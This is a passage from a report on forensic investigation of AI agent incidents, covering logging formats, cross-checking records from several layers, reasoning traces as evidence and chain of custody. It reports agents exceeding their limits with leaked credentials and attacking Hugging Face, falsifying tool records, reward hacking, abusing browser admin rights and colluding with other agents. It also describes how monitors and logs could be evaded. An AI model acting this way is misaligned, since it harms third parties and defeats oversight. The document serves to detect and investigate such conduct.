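The researchers first read OpenClaw's source code to see where it might store data. They then installed it on a virtual machine running Debian Linux and copied the whole disk after each action they took, from setting it up to sending it requests. Software compared each copy with the one before it and listed the files that had appeared, vanished or changed. The researchers filtered out the operating system's own activity, opened the remaining files and checked them against the actions they had just taken. They didn't examine main memory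 or network traffic, or test how long the evidence lasts.

Most of the evidence is in one hidden folder, `.openclaw`, in the user's home directory. The runtime log is in the system's folder for temporary files.

| File | Contents | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| `openclaw.json` and its backups | Model, permissions, messaging channels | Investigators can only approximate the settings in force at a given moment |
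| `agents/{id}/sessions/*.jsonl` | One transcript per session | Little, because deleting a session only renames the file |
| `agents/{id}/sessions/sessions.json` | Index of sessions, with links from subagents to parents | A cleanup setting can remove entries |
| `workspace/*.md`, `workspace/memory/` | The agent's persona, notes about the user, daily memory | Edits that the user made directly |
| `cron/` | Scheduled jobs and their history | Some jobs run in a session of their own, so the main transcript omits them |
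| `subagents/runs.json` | Which subagents ran, on what task and when | OpenClaw may remove an entry as soon as the subagent finishes, or by default an hour after creating it |
| `/tmp/openclaw/*.log` | Start and end of runs and tool calls | OpenClaw deletes files older than 24 hours |

An investigator could trigger that last deletion by accident. OpenClaw runs the cleanup when it starts its logger, early in each program startup. Restarting a stopped agent a week after an incident, just to look at its settings, may therefore delete the incident's log. It is safer to copy the disk first.

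In OpenClaw's transcripts, as in Codex's, each request and its result share a call number. The result includes the time and whether there was an error. For operating-system commands, it may also include the running time and the exit code, a number that programs return to signal success or failure. The runtime log records the start and end of each call under the same call number. If a call is in the runtime log but not in the transcript, somebody may have edited the transcript. Investigators can make this check only while the runtime log exists, which may be for little more than a day.

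A parent agent starts a subagent with a tool call that contains the task and the new session's number. The index may also list the parent. Even if OpenClaw has removed the index entry, the subagent's transcript often survives, so an investigator can search other transcripts for its session number.

Gruber and Hilgert sort all this evidence into five groups, which investigators can use as a checklist for other agents:

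- **Reasoning and cognition:** the reasoning traces, and which model produced them.
- **Identity and configuration:** the agent's settings, persona, tools and permissions.
- **Knowledge and recall:** what the agent had stored in memory, including notes about its user.
- **Communication:** messages, attachments and the channels they came through.
- **Actions and effects:** tool calls, scheduled jobs and work handed to subagents.

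The researchers compared the groups with the evidence earlier studies had found in ChatGPT's phone app and in AutoGen, a framework for building teams of agents. All of that evidence fitted into the groups, although comparing published lists is a fairly weak test. AutoGen runs real agents, but the groups for reasoning and for actions were empty for it. The earlier researchers hadn't looked for that kind of evidence, and AutoGen's developers had deprecated its runtime logging.

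OpenClaw also lacks some of the records investigators most want. It doesn't keep the exact text given to the model or the full descriptions of the tools the model could choose from. The runtime log sometimes lists the tools without a session number, so investigators have to use the time to guess which run a list belongs to. They can partly rebuild old versions of a memory file from the transcript, which includes whatever the agent read from the file or wrote to it. The reasoning traces contain only what the model provider chose to send.

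### A record of one tool call

Developers could close many of these gaps by having the harness save a complete record of each tool call. Here is one, with all values invented, for the script that downloaded C's order table.

| Field | Question for the investigator | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Run and parent run | Which run acted, and did another agent start it? | `run-0417`, no parent |
| Call number | Which result belongs to which request? | `call-23` |
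| Versions | What would we have to restore to run this again? | Model `a-2.1`, harness `5.4.0`, hash of the system prompt |
| Instruction source | Who asked for this? | The manager's first message, which didn't mention C's storage |
| Exact arguments | What did the agent try to do? | The full script, without the secret part of the key |
| Credential | Whose access did it use? | Key identifier ending `7Q4M`, not issued by A, first seen in the result of `call-19` |
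| Destination | Whose systems did it reach? | Sandbox `b-5512`; C's storage, according to the network log |
| Time | Where does it belong in the sequence? | 14:02:10.000 to 14:02:50.000 UTC |
| Approval | Did a person or a rule allow it? | Standing rule: commands in the sandbox need no approval |
| Result | What did the agent learn? | `6.4`, plus the hash of any file the script left behind |
| Error | Did it fail, and how? | None, exit code 0 |

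The harness already has most of these values when it makes the call, but the credential is harder to record. A never issued C's key, and the harness can't determine what the script will do with it. But it can search the arguments for text that looks like a key and check whether the same text appeared in an earlier result. AWS access keys are easier to handle because they have two parts, an identifier that AWS writes in its customers' logs and a secret that signs the requests. If A's harness saves the identifier and removes the secret, A can use the identifier as a join key between its own records and those logs, and nobody can log in with it.

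Ezell and colleagues ask developers to record how the agent gained access to each tool. Their examples are credentials from the user, credentials from the developer, an account the agent created, and tools that anyone may use. None of these covers a key that the agent found in a public file, or the leaked credentials that OpenAI's agents used in July. The record needs another category for credentials the agent found on its own.

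The harness also cannot record the destination by itself. It can record only that it sent a command to a sandbox at B, so C's address has to come from a network log.

For each call, the record should show whether a person approved that specific call, a rule allowed it, or nothing checked it. An empty approval field could mean either of the last two. OpenClaw, for example, can hold risky calls until a person authorizes them, and an investigator would want to know whether a person authorized the call in question.

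As the instruction source, the harness can record the message that started the run, but it can't determine which of the texts in the context window led the model to make a particular tool call. If it asks the model and saves the answer, it should label the answer as the model's own account.

The harness should save the first part of the record before it runs the command and add the rest afterward. If the sandbox had crashed halfway through the download, a harness that logged only finished calls would have no record of the call C complained about.

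### Proposed formats

Several groups have published formats or lists of what to keep. They differ most in how much of a call's content they save.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out common names for the details of model requests and tool calls, so that different monitoring products can read them. In the version that preceded a reorganization in June 2026, only the operation name is required for every tool call, though a failed call also needs an error type. The tool's name, type and call number are recommended. The software saves the arguments and the result only if a developer opts in.

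A sample record from OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* shows the effect. An agent looks up the weather in Paris, and the record of the tool call contains the tool's name (`get_weather`), its type and a call number, but not the city or the forecast. In the A-B-C case, a record like this would show that the agent ran a command for 40 seconds.

A companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, adds the agent's identifier and version, the conversation's identifier, the model requested, and the model that produced the response. The field for the provider's name is less reliable because several companies offer models through an interface that copies OpenAI's, so monitoring software may record "openai" when another company served the model. An investigator who relied on this field could ask the wrong company for its logs.

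These conventions aren't finished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June, and that on August 21 they still had the status "Development" and no official release.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) is more about why an agent acted. Vispute and Kadam, who work at Oracle, use the example of an agent that looks for the cause of database failures. In their format, the Agent Execution Record, the agent writes down at each step why it chose the action, what it concluded from the result and how that changed its plan. An agent might test the same network component in two runs, once because it is working down a checklist and once because it recognized a code in an error message. The tool calls would be identical, and only the stated reasons would differ.

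The format also includes the versions of the agent, model and prompt, and the chain of people and systems that authorized the work. Its obvious weakness is that the agent supplies the reasons itself. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that it may invent a neat explanation afterward or fill the fields with plausible but empty text. They published the proposal with a reference implementation in March 2026 and said that testing on varied workloads was still under way.

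*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) prioritizes privacy. Each record identifies the agent, its version, the session, the kind of action, the outcome and the time, but must not contain raw inputs or outputs. A tool call's arguments and the reply appear only as hashes, and the reasoning may be hashed or omitted. Developers who want the originals have to keep them in a separate system, linked by record number. Each record also contains a hash of the previous one, to expose later changes.

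A hash of the whole script would be of limited use to A's investigators. If they already had a copy of the script, they could confirm that it was the one the agent ran. But if C sent them the stolen key and asked which run had used it, they couldn't search for the key, because a script's contents can't be read from its hash. The draft's authorization field doesn't help either, since it records only the type of credential, such as an API key.

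The draft's most useful idea is that every record states whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. The record of a refused request must come from before the action, because a record written later is no evidence that anything stopped the action. In systems that EU law treats as high-risk, an action that changes something outside the agent needs two records, one for the permission and one for the result. But the label is only as trustworthy as the software that writes it. In the draft's example, a record labeled as written before a call also gives the call's duration, 145 milliseconds, which can only be measured after the call ends.

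The draft has little official standing. It is an individual submission to the IETF, the body behind many internet standards. Sharif had no responsible director there when the first version appeared in March 2026. The second version, from August, expires on February 19, 2027.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) is a standard way to connect agents to tools that run as separate programs called servers. Its logging feature lets a server send messages to the agent's software, each with a severity level and, optionally, the name of the component that wrote it. These messages were never a full record of an agent's actions, and the revision of July 28, 2026 deprecated the feature. It stays in the standard for at least twelve months, but new software should not adopt it. For structured records, the documentation recommends OpenTelemetry, whose conventions leave out the arguments passed to tools unless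 someone opts in to recording them.

The revision also documents where a request should carry its Model Context Protocol trace number, which makes matching easier. But if the connection breaks during a reply, software using the protocol must now resend the request under a new number. One decision by an agent can therefore appear as two requests in the server's log, and if the tool makes payments, both payments may have gone through. According to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28*, the revision also removes the session header, so investigators can no longer use it to group an agent's requests.

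Ezell and colleagues give the most complete list of what to keep, though they don't propose a format. They want full inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, including filters and any second model that checks the first. For tools, they add the agent's instructions for using them, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. An ordinary log won't include some of this. For example, if an agent uses a web browser and the log consists of screenshots, it may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data policy in an earlier session.

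| | OpenTelemetry | Vispute and Kadam | Sharif | Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arguments and result** | Only if switched on | Yes | Hashes | Yes |
| **Versions** | Agent and model, if available | Agent, model and prompt | Agent; model optional | Model and system, with change logs |
| **Reasons** | No separate field | Intent, conclusion, effect on the plan | Optional hash | Reasoning traces |
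| **Credential** | No field | The access policy behind it | Type only | How the agent got access |
| **Status** | In development, no release by August 21, 2026 | Research proposal, March 2026 | Individual draft, August 2026 | Recommendations, 2025 |

None of them would produce the whole record for `call-23`. Developers could come closest by using OpenTelemetry's names, turning on content capture, and adding fields for the credential and the approval. They could do that now, though other companies' software wouldn't recognize the added fields.

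### Records from several layers

Even a complete record of `call-23` would be one program's version of events. Other software handled the same call and can keep its own log:

- The **model server** has the text that went into the model and the text that came out.
- The **harness** has the tool calls, the approvals and the results that it passed back.
- The **operating system** in the sandbox can log the programs that ran and the files they touched.
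- The **network** equipment can log where the traffic went, when, and how much there was.
- The **receiving service**, here C's storage, logs the requests that reached it.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) base their design on this principle in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*. The user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own part under a shared identifier. The service records the request as it arrived, not as the agent described it. The program that records an agent should also be separate from the agent, because an agent's own log can't settle a dispute with a third party. This proposal is also an individual draft, and its first version was set to expire on November 19, 2026.

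When two layers disagree, investigators learn something that neither log shows alone. Often the cause is dull, and they should rule that out first.

| Disagreement | Dull explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model server sent a tool call that the harness didn't log | The harness blocked the call or crashed | Somebody deleted the entry |
| The harness logged one command, the operating system another | The harness adds standard setup commands | The agent disguised what it was running |
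| A program ran that no tool call started | It was a scheduled system job | An earlier call left it behind, or there is an intruder |
| C logged A's credential, but A's network log shows no connection to C | A's network log has a gap | The agent used a relay, or somebody else has the credential |
| The harness logged a success, but C has no matching request | C had logging switched off | The script or the agent made up the result |

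Suppose C's log shows that C refused all 500 of the script's requests because the key had expired, but the harness recorded a successful call with exit code 0 and an average of 6.4 days. The average that the purchasing manager has been relying on must then have come from somewhere else, perhaps a default value in the script. A's transcript alone would give no reason to suspect this.

Vispute and Kadam automated this kind of comparison. A small program sits between the agent and its tool servers and copies every request and reply. A hook in the command shell, the program that runs typed commands, logs each command before it runs. A third program watches for new, changed and deleted files. After the run, a script compares these logs with the agent's own record, looking for calls that the agent hid, invented or misreported. In one case, an agent reported a search in the Montreal region but had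 sent a request for Ashburn.

The paper's claim that the agent can't disable the shell hook seems optimistic, because the shell has a built-in command for removing such hooks and programs that don't use the shell never trigger them. In the A-B-C case, the hook would log the command that started the script, but the setup would miss the script's 500 requests because none of its three programs monitors the network.

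The comparison script also calculates a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the logs match. Investigators shouldn't rely on it much, because a single hidden call might be the theft and would barely lower the score. If an agent reported 500 calls correctly and hid one, the logs would still match on 99.8 percent of the calls.

Agreement between layers is strong evidence only if the agent couldn't have altered both. If the harness writes two logs to the same disk, an agent that controls the disk can change both. The July agents had full control of the Modal customer's sandbox, so they could have edited any log inside it. It would have been much harder for them to change a log that a network device outside the sandbox had already sent elsewhere.

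### The case against recording everything

Developers have good reasons to keep less than investigators would like. OpenTelemetry leaves out content by default because content is often large and sensitive, and because companies may need to control access to users' data separately from operational data.

The volume depends heavily on how the harness saves the text. Suppose that a run has 300 steps, and that each step adds 8 kilobytes. The new text comes to 2.4 megabytes. But a harness like Codex's resends the whole history at every step, so a developer who saved each request in full would need

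8 × (1 + 2 + … + 300) = 361,200 kilobytes

or about 361 megabytes, 150 times as much. Ten thousand such runs would take up 3.6 terabytes. (If the harness condensed the history along the way, the total would be lower.)

Most of that is repetition, so the harness could save each piece of text once, under its hash, and then save a list of hashes for each request. The lists would contain 45,150 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 1.4 megabytes, which would bring the total for the run to 3.8 megabytes. Investigators could then rebuild the exact text the harness sent at any step, which OpenClaw's files don't allow. Anything the provider's server added would still be missing.

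Sharif's records are even smaller because they contain no content. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 of them a day would generate 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year before compression. Storage alone is therefore a weak argument against keeping at least a basic record of every call.

Secrets in the logs are a more serious problem. Tool calls contain passwords, access keys and customers' data, so a log that collects them in one place is worth stealing. An agent that can read old logs may also find credentials there and use them. OpenClaw stores the keys for its model provider and messaging accounts in the same folder as the evidence, so an investigator who copies the folder, and anyone who receives that copy, gets working credentials. The owner should replace the keys promptly and keep a record of the old identifiers.

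Signing records adds little delay. Sharif puts the time to prepare, hash and sign each one at about 2 milliseconds, which adds 0.6 seconds to a run of 300 calls. Getting a trusted timestamp from an outside service takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. An agent that requested one separately for each of 10,000 records a day would spend between 8 and 33 minutes waiting, so the draft recommends timestamping records in batches.

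Writing the record before the action has a less obvious drawback. If the log storage fails, the harness must either stop the agent or let it continue unrecorded. A developer might reasonably let the agent keep reading local files but make it wait before sending a payment.

### Keeping less without losing the evidence

Developers can reduce these risks by saving a hash instead of the content. This suits large files that another company also holds. Short results, such as an average of 6.4 days, are easy to guess and check against the hash, so hashing protects them poorly. Sharif's draft nevertheless describes its content hashes as impossible to reverse.

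The harness can also redact secrets before it writes the log, so that they never reach the disk. If it replaces each one with asterisks, investigators lose a join key, but it can write a hash instead. A long, random access key is practically impossible to guess, so an ordinary hash is safe. C can calculate the same hash from its own copy of the key and ask A to search for it. For a short password, the harness should use a keyed hash, which mixes in a secret that only A has. A can then still recognize the same password in two runs, but outsiders can't test guesses against the hash.

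Automatic redaction will miss some secrets, particularly if the agent has scrambled them, as the July agents often did. It can also remove data that isn't secret, such as a file hash that looks like a key. A company that needs the originals can encrypt them and keep them in a separate store that few people can open. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping sensitive data in external storage with separate access controls, so that the ordinary log contains only a reference. Its document still lists a standard format for those references as a to-do, so for now each company has to invent its own.

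Sampling, which means saving only some of the activity, is riskier. Suppose three calls matter in the A-B-C case: the one that found the key, the one that ran the script and the one that passed the result on. If A saved a random 1 percent of its calls, the chance of having all three would be one in a million. If it saved a random 1 percent of its runs in full, the chance would be one in a hundred.

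A harness can record only a sample of harmless calls, but it should record every call that changes something, such as a payment, a deletion or a message. It should also record every call that uses a credential, contacts another organization or runs code the agent wrote, because it can't tell in advance what that code will do. In the A-B-C case, the script only read a table at C, so a harness that sampled all calls that changed nothing could have discarded the most important call of the run. The harness should also keep refused calls, because if an agent was refused several times before it gained access, those attempts are useful evidence about its intentions.

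That leaves little to sample apart from routine reading inside the company. Even there, the harness should keep the text the model read if the model later made one of the protected calls, because any of that text may have influenced the call. OpenTelemetry's conventions let developers attach a routine that uploads the full instructions, inputs and outputs of a model request even when the sampler discards the rest of the record.

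## Reasoning traces as evidence

A complete record of `call-23` would show that the agent ran a script with C's key, but not whether it knew the key was private. The reasoning trace is usually the best evidence of what the agent knew. However, investigators often can't get the full trace, and a model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its action.

### What a trace adds to the log

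Traces can help establish an agent's aim. Wijk and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the hour when the most agents joined, and tag every motive each agent expressed. It found 97 agents interested in the test's scorer, 89 looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 25 following another agent's assignment. It judged the scorer to be the main interest of roughly 60 percent. The researchers didn't have time to check the tags carefully, and they found these motives hard to separate. Tool calls would have helped even less, because an agent downloads a private dataset the same way whatever it wants the data for.

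Traces can also show where an idea came from. The July agents worked hard to falsify their tool records because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they got their answers. OpenAI ran no such check. An investigator who had only the tool calls might have assumed that the agents were hiding from OpenAI's staff.

Some agents wrote that they were crossing a boundary. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Clearer instructions alone might not have stopped that agent.

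Reasoning traces also record plans that agents considered but didn't carry out. One agent found email credentials in the Modal customer's sandbox and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It consulted the message board, another agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. The mail server's log would contain no sign of this. In all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none that tried. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. A company could address the second reason by giving agents a way to report problems.

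### OpenAI's search through old traces

After the intrusion, OpenAI searched the reasoning, actions and final outputs of millions of past training and evaluation runs. It wanted to know whether the July behavior had appeared earlier, while the models were still learning. The reviews looked for several kinds of misconduct:

- **Cheating** rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most of it consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but found a flaw that let it copy the original into its submission. It earned a reward for this, which reinforced the behavior.
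- **Probing the surrounding systems** also increased during one of the training runs behind the main model. An agent told to give a social media post a particular time had no tool for setting one. It discovered that its browser had full administrative rights and used them to change the time directly.
- **Unauthorized communication between agents** stayed roughly constant overall in one such run, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

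These findings suggest that training had rewarded some of the habits behind the intrusion, which nobody could have learned from the July logs. But OpenAI doesn't report how often its reviews missed misconduct or flagged harmless behavior. Part of a rising rate could also come from the models writing more openly about what they were doing, although the reviews covered actions as well as reasoning.

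OpenAI now runs similar checks while its agents work. It says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but doesn't explain how it arrived at this estimate. If the breach began when the first secrets leaked, at 04:38 on July 11, the page would have gone out before 04:38 on July 10. By then the agents had been exchanging messages on the rebuilt server for about 36 hours, and many had written openly about cheating, so the claim is plausible.

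It's unclear whether paging staff would have prevented the breach. Staff who saw agents using the message board on June 27 let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, though, paged staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It's also unclear how much the reasoning would have contributed to the alert, because the monitoring system reads tool calls too. In a preliminary experiment, a separate OpenAI system that reviews risky tool calls before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it checked.

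### Does the trace report what drove the action?

A model often has to write out intermediate steps to solve a hard problem because it can't do all the work in one pass, so the writing is part of how it reaches the answer. On an easier problem, it may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. Explanations given later are even weaker evidence. If A asks the agent next week why it used C's key, the model will infer a likely reason from whatever history it receives, much as an outsider would.

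Even when the model needs to write something, what it writes may not match its computation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a readable trace can mislead, each needing its own test.

| What goes wrong | How researchers test for it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it | Add a hint that changes the answer | The trace doesn't mention the hint |
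| The model needs the space to compute, but the words don't reflect the computation | Alter or remove parts of the trace | Performance doesn't fall as expected |
| The model hides information in its choice or order of words | Reword the trace but keep its meaning | Performance falls |

Results from the hint test would help an investigator decide how much to read into a trace that leaves something out. Suppose that when a planted instruction changes what a model does, the trace mentions it 40 percent of the time, and that when the instruction has no effect, the trace still gives it as a reason 1 percent of the time. Before reading the trace, A's investigators think it equally likely that a hidden instruction did or didn't lead the agent to use C's key. If the trace gives the instruction as the reason, the probability that it did rises to

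0.40 / (0.40 + 0.01) ≈ 98 percent

If the trace doesn't mention the instruction, the probability falls only to

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.99) ≈ 38 percent

An admission in a reasoning trace can therefore be strong evidence even when the absence of one is weak evidence. Real rates will vary with the model and the task, and rates measured on short test questions may not hold for an agent that has been working for two days.

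A faithful trace can still mislead its reader. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability. Faithfulness is whether the trace reflects the computation behind the output, and monitorability is whether someone reading the trace or the answer can detect the behavior they are looking for. The study tested both with 200 tasks in which the open-weight model DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code.

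To test whether the model's written reasoning was faithful, researchers identified a pattern in its internal activity that appeared when it wrote that the code had a flaw. When they neutralized this pattern, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they neutralized random patterns. This suggests some connection between what the model wrote and what it concluded, although the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

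To test monitorability, the researchers gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer. The jury graded the analysis exactly right 42 percent of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53 percent. The jury also did worse than that simple rule when the researchers repeated the test on two larger models. Across all three models tested, it recognized only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one case, it unanimously accepted a technical explanation that two human reviewers rejected. The jurors were older models, and current ones may do better, but they had far more help than an investigator usually gets, because an investigator rarely has the correct answer.

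A second study, by Li and colleagues, had the opposite result. They gave a model factual questions with hints that appealed to an authority, and a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did just as well, and seven analyses of the model's internal activity did not isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor's success on this small set of cases was not evidence that the traces were faithful.

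Other research from 2026 is also mixed. According to *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, larger models rely more on their written steps. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* warns that monitoring can fail even on tasks the model needs its reasoning trace to solve.

The newest models may leave reasoning traces that are less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.1 percent on this control and Astra scored 60.9 percent. According to the system card, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, telling Astra about a monitor can make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.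 Davies and Bearman add that Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning.

Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to try. OpenAI has found no sign of hidden codes in Astra's reasoning and considers the model better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. But if the flagging system relied partly on the models' reasoning, a model that wrote less about its misconduct would also have received fewer flags.

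Other developers have reported smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier Mythos model with the most effective prompt. Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon after allowing for the length of the reasoning, though it considers the model harder to monitor than its predecessors. An investigator should therefore look for test results on the exact model in the case.

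### Who holds the raw trace

An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can save all the text the model generates. If another company serves the model, the operator may get much less of that text.

| What the provider returns | What the operator can save | Who can produce the raw trace |
|---|---|---|
| The raw text | All of it | The operator, and the provider if it kept a copy |
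| A summary | The summary | The provider, if it kept a copy |
| Encrypted reasoning | Text that the operator can't read | The provider, using its own copy or the operator's encrypted one |
| No reasoning | Tool calls and answers | The provider, if it kept a copy |

An operator that has opted out of data retention may have the only copy of an encrypted reasoning trace, while the provider has the only key. Investigators should ask the operator to preserve the encrypted text, even though it looks useless, and ask the provider to preserve the key, because the trace can't be recovered without both.

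A summary is a poor substitute for the full reasoning trace. Li and colleagues point out that summarizing can remove hesitation, changes of mind and self-correction, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They didn't test providers' summaries, but the A-B-C case illustrates the risk. Suppose the agent wrote, "This key looks private. The file doesn't say. I'll try it anyway." A summary such as "Used an available key to access order data" would be accurate but would omit what C wants to know, which is that the agent thought the key looked private and used it anyway.

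Long runs create a different gap when the harness condenses the agent's history. Suppose the agent reads that C's key is private, and an hour later the harness condenses the history to "storage key found in public file". The agent then uses the key, and its trace contains no sign of doubt. An investigator who read only that part would conclude that the agent never saw the warning. The agent had seen it earlier in the run, but in a sense no longer had it when it used the key. Investigators should mark every point where the harness condensed the history, and recover the earlier text if they can.

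In July, resets of the agents' sandboxes similarly erased recent parts of some transcripts and of the agents' own context. Wijk and colleagues found an agent reasoning about messages it had written but didn't remember sending. OpenAI also found agents using the condensing step to hide how they had obtained an answer.

Some agents use models from several companies, perhaps one to plan and another to write code. Suppose in the A-B-C case, the planning model reads the public file and passes the coding model only the key and an instruction to fetch the order table. The planning model's provider then holds the reasoning about whether the key was private, while the coding model's provider holds the reasoning about the script. The latter may show only that the coding model treated the key as valid. Neither provider can decrypt the other's reasoning. The harness's log has to record which model wrote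 each item, or A won't know which company to ask.

Investigators may also struggle to understand the raw text. In another case, OpenAI published plain-language interpretations alongside agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original, as Davies and Bearman suggest. In their paraphrases, Wijk and colleagues marked the phrases whose meaning they were unsure of. Other investigators should do the same, and keep the original wording next to any paraphrase.

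### How to weigh a trace

A trace is best treated like a witness statement. It may be true and important, but its existence doesn't prove its contents. Investigators can split it into separate claims and check each one. Li and colleagues propose labeling each step in an argument about a trace as supported, unsupported or assumed, and these labels suit an investigation well.

Suppose that before running the script, the agent in the A-B-C case wrote: "The manager approved access to suppliers' systems. The file says anyone may try this key. I'll use it to get the average and nothing else."

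| Claim | Check | Finding | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager approved the access | The manager's messages | They don't mention suppliers' systems | Unsupported |
| The file offered the key to anyone | The stored result of `call-19` | It contains that sentence | Supported |
| The agent used the key to get the order table | The script and C's log | Both contain the key's identifier and the table's name | Supported |
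| It wanted only the average | The script and the sandbox's files | The script prints only the average, but B has deleted the sandbox | Assumed |
| It used the key because of the sentence in the file | Reruns with and without the sentence | Nobody has done them | Assumed |

A can now state firmly that the agent read an offer of the key and then used it. It can say that the agent used the key because of the offer only if it assumes the trace is faithful, and it should give its confidence as moderate until someone does the reruns. It can't state that the manager approved anything. Investigators can also look into whether the agent invented the approval or a condensed history introduced it.

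Checks across many runs can also support an agent's stated reason. Many July agents wrote that they were cheating because their tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in its version of ExploitGym (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. This doesn't prove any one agent's motive, but we would expect this pattern if the agents were right about their tasks and turned to the board for that reason.

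How far to trust a reasoning trace also depends on whether the agent expected anyone to read it. The July agents worked hard to falsify their tool records, but Wijk and colleagues found that they seemed uninterested in disguising their thoughts. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" This makes their traces more believable, and some traces identified the tool results that the agents had falsified. An innocent explanation deserves less trust if the agent knew about a monitor, while an admission of wrongdoing usually deserves more because the agent had less to gain by inventing it.

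When a reasoning trace conflicts with an independent log of the agent's actions, the log is the better guide to what happened. If the agent wrote that it would read one table but C's log shows that it read twelve, investigators should accept the log's count. The trace may still help explain the difference. The agent might have changed its plan, misunderstood its own script or written something false. Investigators should check the next few steps of reasoning, where an agent that had made a mistake might react to the unexpected result.

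The person or model reading the trace can also make mistakes. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of their analysis, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was analyzing. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labeled it as temporary diagnostics. The model's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Asked to look again, a second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. A person should check any important finding by reading the original passage and the steps around it. A second model can search for evidence against the agent's explanation.

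### Should developers have to keep raw traces?

The case for keeping raw reasoning traces is that nobody knows in advance which questions an incident will raise. OpenAI could look for the origins of the July behavior in earlier training because it still had the traces. If it had kept only summaries, it would have been limited to what the summarizing model included. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete activity logs, including reasoning, for an initial period and extend that period if an investigation becomes necessary. Outsiders also need raw traces to check developers' claims about them. Davies and Bearman point out that a third party can't reproduce a faithfulness or monitoring score without the text it was based on.

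Developers have reasons to resist keeping or sharing raw reasoning traces. Competitors could train their own models on them, and a model may write dangerous information in its reasoning that it leaves out of its answer. These are strong objections to publishing traces or sending them to every customer, but much weaker objections to keeping them in a restricted store. Some developers have already shared raw traces with outside evaluators under agreed terms, so limited access is possible. Traces can also contain customers' personal data, which limits how long a company should keep them.

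A more serious objection is that traces may become less informative as models improve. A rule requiring companies to keep them could then give investigators and regulators false confidence. Davies and Bearman accept that preserving readable reasoning would deserve less priority if monitors no longer did better with it than with the actions alone. For now, the July traces have resolved questions about aims and beliefs that no other record could, and even an unfaithful trace can lead investigators to something they can check elsewhere.

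Keeping traces for investigators to read could also tempt developers to train their models to avoid incriminating thoughts. Davies and Bearman cite research showing that penalizing such content can teach a model to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. A rule on keeping raw traces would therefore work better if developers also had to disclose whether they had trained on the content of the reasoning, because such training affects how much the traces should be trusted.

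## Chain of custody when records pass between organizations

The chain of custody for a piece of evidence is the documented history of who collected, held, copied and examined it. Inside one company, a colleague can often fill a gap in that history from memory. Such gaps are harder to fill between companies, because company C's investigators weren't there when company B's engineer copied the log, and the two companies may end up on opposite sides of a lawsuit.

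### The standard procedure

The main written guidance is older than today's AI agents. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), usually called RFC 3227, contains advice for system administrators. The IETF lists no revision since. SP 800-86, a 2006 guide from the US standards institute NIST, divides forensic work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. The international standard ISO/IEC 27037 (2012) covers the early stages, from identifying evidence to preserving it. The British edition, BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 27037:2016* (2012), is current but under review.

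In outline, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Identify the evidence. List the systems involved and who controls each one. In the A-B-C case, these include A's harness, B's sandbox and network gateway, and C's storage log.
2. Preserve it. Suspend scheduled deletion and close off the routes by which an outsider could change the data.
3. Collect it, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. Where possible, copy the whole disk bit by bit, and note how far the machine's clock is from UTC. Run the copying tools from read-only media, because an intruder may have replaced the ones on the machine.
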